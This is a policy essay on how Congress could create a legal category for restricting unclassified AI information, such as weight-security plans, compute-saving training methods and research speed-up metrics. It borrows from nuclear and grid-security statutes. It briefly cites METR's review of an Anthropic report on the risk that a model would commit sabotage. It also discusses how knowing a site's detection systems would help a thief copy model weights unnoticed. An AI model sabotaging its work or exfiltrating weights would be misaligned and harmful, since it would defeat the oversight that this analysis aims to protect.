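A 2015 law, codified in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders to protect the electric grid without notice or a hearing, but each order expires within 15 days unless the President finds that it is still needed. An AI statute could strike a similar compromise between speed and public comment by letting an agency restrict information immediately for a few months while it took comments on a permanent rule. Sections 147 and 148 of the Atomic Energy Act also allow orders without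 public comment, but set no deadline for those orders to expire.

The statute would have to expressly cite FOIA's third exemption, because a law enacted since 2009 can support that exemption only if it does so. The 2015 law cites it for Critical Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), a category of unclassified grid information that federal agencies produce or receive.

### Which subjects and harms to name

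A closed list works well for security details because buildings, alarms and access controls change slowly, and Congress could describe them in much the same words it used in section 147.

Techniques are much harder to list. If Congress names specific methods, researchers will know what they may publish but the list will soon be out of date, while a term as broad as "training methods" would hardly limit what officials can restrict. A published list could also reveal what it is supposed to protect. If an agency announced that it was restricting a particular way of generating training data, rivals would know to investigate that method. METR had a similar problem with Anthropic's redactions, some of which it found hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information.

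Congress could name a few broad kinds of technique and let the agency keep the details in restricted guidance, which judges and congressional committees could read. But a university researcher could not tell whether the guidance covered her work, and she could reasonably make the same complaint that universities made about DOE's first draft.

RAND's security levels don't help here because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave this choice to each organization, whereas a legal category would need one rule for everyone.

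For the harm test, theft and sabotage carry over easily from the nuclear statutes. Theft would mean copying a model's weights, and sabotage would include damaging a data center or secretly altering a model. Harm from what other people build is more difficult to address. Section 148 covers this for nuclear weapons by naming their "illegal production", but building a powerful AI system is generally legal. Congress could name a crime that AI might make easier, such as producing a biological weapon. That would keep the test narrow but leave out the danger that worries many people most, that companies and governments will race to build systems they can't control.

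### Developers that have no license

Section 147 protects information about a "licensee's or applicant's" security. Title 42 of the U.S. Code also places the duty to fingerprint people who will see SGI on companies that have an NRC license or certificate, have applied for one, or have told the NRC that they intend to apply. An AI statute with the same wording would apply to nobody.

One solution is to create a license for developing advanced models. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration already has a "de facto" licensing system, although which models it covered was still unclear in October. A formal license would give an agency a strong way to enforce secrecy, since a company that broke the rules could lose permission to operate. But it would also let the agency decide who may build advanced AI, a much larger power than it needs to protect a security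 plan.

Congress could instead impose the duty directly on anyone who develops or stores a covered model, and enforce it with fines. Section 147 is a precedent for this, because its civil penalties apply to violators without a license. The new statute would still have to define "covered model". A definition based on training compute would miss a growing number of capable models as algorithms improved, while one based on tested abilities would be harder for a company to apply before it finished training.

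A direct duty is probably enough for security details, because few sites hold the weights of the most advanced models and their owners already want to protect them. A direct duty would be less effective for techniques, because people can discover them without belonging to any organization the agency knows about.

### Researchers from other countries

The NSA may require clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Clearances normally require US citizenship, so this could exclude many researchers in the field. The background check for Safeguards Information (SGI) does not, in principle, exclude noncitizens, but an FBI records search reveals little about someone who has lived mostly abroad.

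The argument for treating foreign researchers differently is that a foreign government can put pressure on their relatives at home. An employer would find this pressure hard to detect, and the researcher might have no good way to resist it.

Taking away a researcher's access to the files would not make her forget a method she helped to invent, and might lead her to take a job in another country. Citizens can also leak information without meaning to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways that adversaries could obtain insights, and warn that casual conversations and conference talks are major risks that technical controls alone cannot address.

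A reasonable compromise would be to judge each person's circumstances and limit everyone's access to the projects they work on. The agency could require closer checks on people with access to several sensitive projects, whatever their citizenship. If it collected fingerprints, Congress should copy section 149's requirement that the NRC's rules ensure the results are used solely for deciding access. Otherwise, the results could easily be used for immigration checks.

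Outside experts need a faster procedure. Under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) rule in the eCFR, a person who wants CEII explains why she needs it and signs a nondisclosure agreement. An official weighs her need against the information's sensitivity. Once FERC verifies that she is a legitimate requester who poses no security risk, she can skip most of the paperwork for further requests that calendar year. This would suit an evaluator who examines several companies' models, but it would protect less against spies than SGI's checks do.

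### Public information and forbidden purposes

DOE exempts a document that people can readily find, but not other documents containing the same information. This rule would work about as well for AI security plans as it does for nuclear sites, but it would work badly for training methods. If a laboratory in China published a method, an American company would still have to keep its own unpublished account of that method secret, while its foreign competitors used the method freely.

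For techniques, the exemption should therefore cover the information itself. The main objection is that a thief or a disgruntled employee could end a restriction by posting the method online. Congress could keep the leaker liable while letting everyone else discuss the method. The opposite rule makes more sense for a security plan, because officially confirming a leaked floor plan could still help a burglar.

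DOE's ban on using the UCNI label to restrain competition would be awkward to copy for AI. Keeping a training method secret restrains competition almost by definition, because rivals would otherwise use it. Read strictly, the ban would prevent the agency from protecting any technique. Without the ban, a company could ask the government to protect its lead in the name of safety.

The statute could forbid restricting information in order to limit competition, but allow restrictions that limit it as a side effect. An official's purpose is hard to prove, so the statute would also need a procedural check. The company that owned the information could propose a restriction, but someone with no financial interest would have to approve it. The other DOE bans, on hiding violations and preventing embarrassment, raise no special problem for AI, and the statute could include them unchanged.

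### Congress, evaluators and whistleblowers

CEII's clause on congressional access is broader than the one in either nuclear section. It denies agencies any authority to withhold information from Congress, its committees and subcommittees, or the Comptroller General, who runs the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Including the Comptroller General would help with AI because GAO could audit the program and employ specialists whom most congressional committees lack.

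However, such clauses only restrain agencies. Most of the important AI information is in private hands, so Congress would also have to require companies to provide it on request. Companies would worry about leaks, since a committee with dozens of members and staff is not very secure. Letting committee members read the most sensitive material at a secure site would reduce the risk. This requirement would not help the British committee that asked Anthropic for METR's full report, since Congress has little reason to give foreign legislatures a right to American companies' secrets. But Congress could make clear that the category doesn't stop a company from sharing its information with an allied government in confidence.

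There is already a working example of access for outside evaluators. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage (METR, 2026). METR had read the unredacted report, and its review discussed the redactions in the public version. This let readers know what an independent expert thought of the missing passages, but the arrangement depended on Anthropic's agreement.

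A statute could turn that practice into a right, but someone would then have to choose the evaluators. If companies choose, critical evaluators may lose access, and if the government chooses, it may favor those who agree with its policy. Congress could have an agency set public standards for expertise and security, accept everyone who meets them, and give rejected applicants a right to appeal. That would burden companies more, since they would have to host evaluators they hadn't picked.

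Neither nuclear section mentions whistleblowers. An AI statute should let employees report restricted information to named officials, including some outside the agency that imposed the restriction, since that agency might be part of the problem. Whether employees may go to the press is harder to decide. A public warning can work when every official has ignored a danger, but an employee who misjudges a document can't undo its release. Congress could protect employees who publicly describe wrongdoing without revealing the restricted details. An engineer could then tell a newspaper that her company had ignored a break-in, but not how the intruder got in.

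### Reviewers and judges

DOE's Reviewing Officials compare documents with written guidance. At an AI company, the documents would include code that people and AI systems change every day, and no reviewer could check each new version. Companies could instead restrict everything in a sensitive project at first and have a reviewer release what was harmless. This would be practical, but it would reverse DOE's method, which controls a document only after someone finds UCNI in it. It would probably restrict far too much unless the company had to release material by a deadline.

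Finding qualified reviewers would be difficult too. The people who best understand a training method usually work for the company that invented it, or for its rivals. Company reviewers would be faster and better informed than government reviewers, but less independent. DOE accepts contractors' employees as reviewers, and its experience at Los Alamos suggests that they need at least regular testing and a reliable official list.

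Congress should also require outside reviewers to check a random sample of restricted documents each year, with published results. The nuclear agencies apparently never did this. A sample of a few hundred documents would give a useful estimate of overuse at a modest cost.

When someone sues for restricted records, a judge should be able to decide the question afresh, as the nuclear sections allow. CEII's law is weaker because it uses the ordinary standard for reviewing agency decisions, under which judges usually ask only whether the agency acted reasonably. But it is stronger in requiring the judge to read the disputed documents in private, which is optional in a FOIA case. An AI statute could combine fresh review with this required private reading. It could also let the judge appoint a neutral expert, since few judges can tell whether a training method is dangerous.

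The Advanced Test Reactor case shows why the timing of a claim matters. Congress could require an agency to claim the AI category in its first response to a request or lose the right to claim it in that case. This would discourage agencies from trying a new label after losing, but an official's mistake could force the release of dangerous information. Congress could let a judge make an exception if the agency shows that the danger is serious and explains why it didn't notice it sooner.

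Lawsuits can lead the government to release records it at first refused to disclose. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued over the White House's unpublished framework. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that less than two weeks later the government had released 132 pages of records. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, was astonished by the speed but thought the records revealed very little.

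### When a restriction should end

CEII is a useful comparison because Congress gave it a time limit, which SGI and UCNI lack. A designation lasts at most five years unless FERC or the Secretary of Energy renews it. They must remove it sooner if they determine that disclosure could no longer impair the grid's security or reliability.

FERC's rule weakens the five-year limit. When a designation lapses, FERC still treats the information as nonpublic, and people who received it under a nondisclosure agreement must keep protecting it, until an official called the CEII Coordinator decides to remove the designation. An overworked Coordinator can therefore keep information secret past the deadline by not acting. Before removal, the company that submitted the information gets at least five business days to comment, and it can appeal.

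An AI statute could avoid this by ending each restriction automatically unless an official renews it in writing and gives a reason. It should also adopt FERC's requirement that a company seeking CEII protection propose and justify how long the protection should last.

Five years is probably much too long to control a training method. On the trend that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, so it would fall by a factor of about 180 in five years. By then, having hidden one method that saves half the computing power would make little difference. The current pace may be different, but one year would be a more sensible starting point, with renewal for the rare method that was still dangerous.

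A security plan may need more than five years, because a building's layout can stay the same for decades. But a fixed date would force someone to check whether the plan was in use. The strongest objection to any automatic deadline is that an agency can't undo a release. Officials learned this when some declassified weapons data proved more useful than they had expected. Since the agency can renew a restriction with only a written explanation, the risk seems manageable if it gets a reminder well before the deadline.

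### An illustrative test

The following test is the author's own illustration, and no legislator or agency has proposed it. It follows the nuclear statutes where possible and adds one subject that neither of them covers. An agency could restrict unclassified information about AI only if all five conditions were true:

1. The information describes detailed measures for protecting the weights of a covered model, or an unpublished method that cuts the computing power needed to train one by at least half.
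2. Disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public safety or national security by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft of the weights, sabotage of the model or the site that holds it, or illegal production of a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.
3. The public cannot readily obtain the information elsewhere.
4. No narrower restriction would prevent the harm.
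5. The restriction ends after five years for security measures, or one year for a method, unless the agency justifies a renewal in writing.

### The security plan of a site that holds model weights

Suppose a company's security plan shows which doors lead to the servers, who can copy the weights, and how the company would detect an unusually large transfer of data. The plan easily meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because a thief who read it could avoid detection. Nobody could work out the details from published research.

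A security plan for model weights closely resembles SGI because both describe one site's defenses, and disclosing either would cause direct harm. If anything, the case for secrecy is stronger for weights, because copying a file, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves nothing missing. The company might never discover the theft if the thief knew how its detection system worked.

Under the fourth condition, the agency could restrict the details of the plan, but the company could still say which security standard it meets, when an outside auditor last inspected the site and whether the site passed.

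The main legal change from section 147 concerns who has to protect the plan. An AI company often rents space in another company's data center, and the owner may know more about the locks than the tenant. Section 147 covers the protection of nuclear material "by whomever possessed". An AI statute could use the same phrase for weights, which would extend the duty to cloud providers and contractors.

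### A training method that halves the computing power needed

Suppose an engineer at a private company finds a way to train a model with half the usual computing power, and the company has told nobody. Her method is neither a security measure nor government information, so it meets the first condition only because the test goes beyond section 147 and DOE's use of section 148. To restrict it, Congress would have to give an agency power over knowledge that a private person developed with private money. The government already claims such power over Restricted Data and some patent applications.

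The second condition is harder to meet. Publishing the method would not help anyone steal weights or sabotage a data center. It might make theft slightly less attractive, because rivals could train a similar model for less money. So the agency would have to argue instead that publishing the method would make an illegal weapon significantly more likely.

Some invented numbers show what that argument requires. Suppose a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon takes 10^26 operations to train, and the new method cuts that to 5 × 10^25. The method matters most for dangerous groups whose computing power falls between those two figures, because groups with less still can't train the model and groups with more already could. Officials have a good case if they know of a group in that range, but otherwise they are guessing that one might exist.

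Even then, secrecy may only delay the group. If other improvements halve the requirement every eight months, the group will be able to train the model in about eight months without the secret method. The delay could help if officials used it to prepare, for example by improving the screening of orders for dangerous genetic material. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), similarly concludes that export controls and related tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma argues that the long-run task is more to control whatever turns models into harms than to control the models themselves.

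Supporters of a broader rule could reply that the effects of separate methods compound. Ten secret methods that each halved the requirement would together cut it by a factor of about 1,000 if their effects were independent. An official who considered each method separately might release all ten because none seemed decisive. This is a serious problem for a test applied to one document at a time. The agency could assess related methods as a group, but that would give it an argument for restricting almost any improvement.

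Congress would also have to decide whether to restrict people who discover the method independently. Restricting only the large developers and their employees would be easier to enforce and less likely to violate the First Amendment, but a graduate student who found the same method could publish it, and the restriction would then end under the third condition. If Congress also restricted independent discoverers, it would recreate the dispute over *The Progressive* with far more potential authors.

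### A report that AI has doubled the pace of research

The third item is a report showing that AI has doubled the speed of a developer's research. It fails the first condition because it describes neither a security measure nor a training method. Even if the list of subjects included speed-up metrics, the report would fail the second condition, because someone couldn't use it to break into a data center and it contains no instructions for building a weapon.

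Congress could cover the report only by adding another harm, such as "significantly accelerating the development of covered models by other developers". Anthropic cited essentially this harm as its reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment.

There is a respectable case for a legal test based on whether disclosure would speed up the AI race. If the greatest danger is that AI systems will become too powerful before anyone can control them, a faster race is harmful even when everyone obeys the law. News that AI has doubled one company's pace could persuade its rivals to move chips and researchers into automating their own work. A test based on theft would protect the weights of today's model but would not cover information that helped five other companies build something more dangerous. Section 148 also gives this approach some support, since it treats another party's production of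 a weapon as a harm in itself.

But section 148 refers to illegal production, and a rival's AI research is usually legal. If helping a lawful competitor counted as harm, the category would be hard to limit, because a product launch, a large chip order or an impressive benchmark score could all encourage rivals to work harder. Every leading company would also have a commercial interest in preventing this harm, so officials could seldom tell whether a restriction served safety or just favored the leading company.

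Congress could narrow the definition of harm to helping hostile governments or developers that don't meet safety requirements. This would partly answer the objection, but anything published for a responsible competitor is also available to an irresponsible one.

Even if Congress counted helping rivals as a harm, it could exempt speed-up metrics from control, much as section 147 exempts the routes and quantities of certain nuclear shipments. The NRC even published a *Public Information Circular for Shipments of Irradiated Reactor Fuel*.

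Speed-up metrics are similarly useful to the public. Brinsa notes that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, partly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Legislators can't judge that argument without knowing how fast research is accelerating. Voters would also want to know whether a company had crossed one of its own warning thresholds, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had.

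The comparison with shipments is imperfect because a town can use a shipment's route to prepare its fire department, while it is less obvious what an ordinary citizen would do with a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Publishing that measure could also start the race that people worry about. But rivals already know that AI helps with research because they use it themselves, so they would probably learn less from the measure than the public would.

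An exemption could follow section 147, which protects public disclosure of a shipment's route but not of the number of guards. It might state that nothing in the law authorizes an agency to restrict disclosure of a developer's estimated overall rate of acceleration, the uncertainty in that estimate, or a general description of how the developer measured it. The agency could still restrict a chart that revealed a secret training method.

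The exemption alone would not have revealed what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, because Anthropic withheld it under a private agreement. Congress would have to require disclosure to get such information. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Such a duty would conflict with an AI category unless Congress first exempted these metrics from the category.
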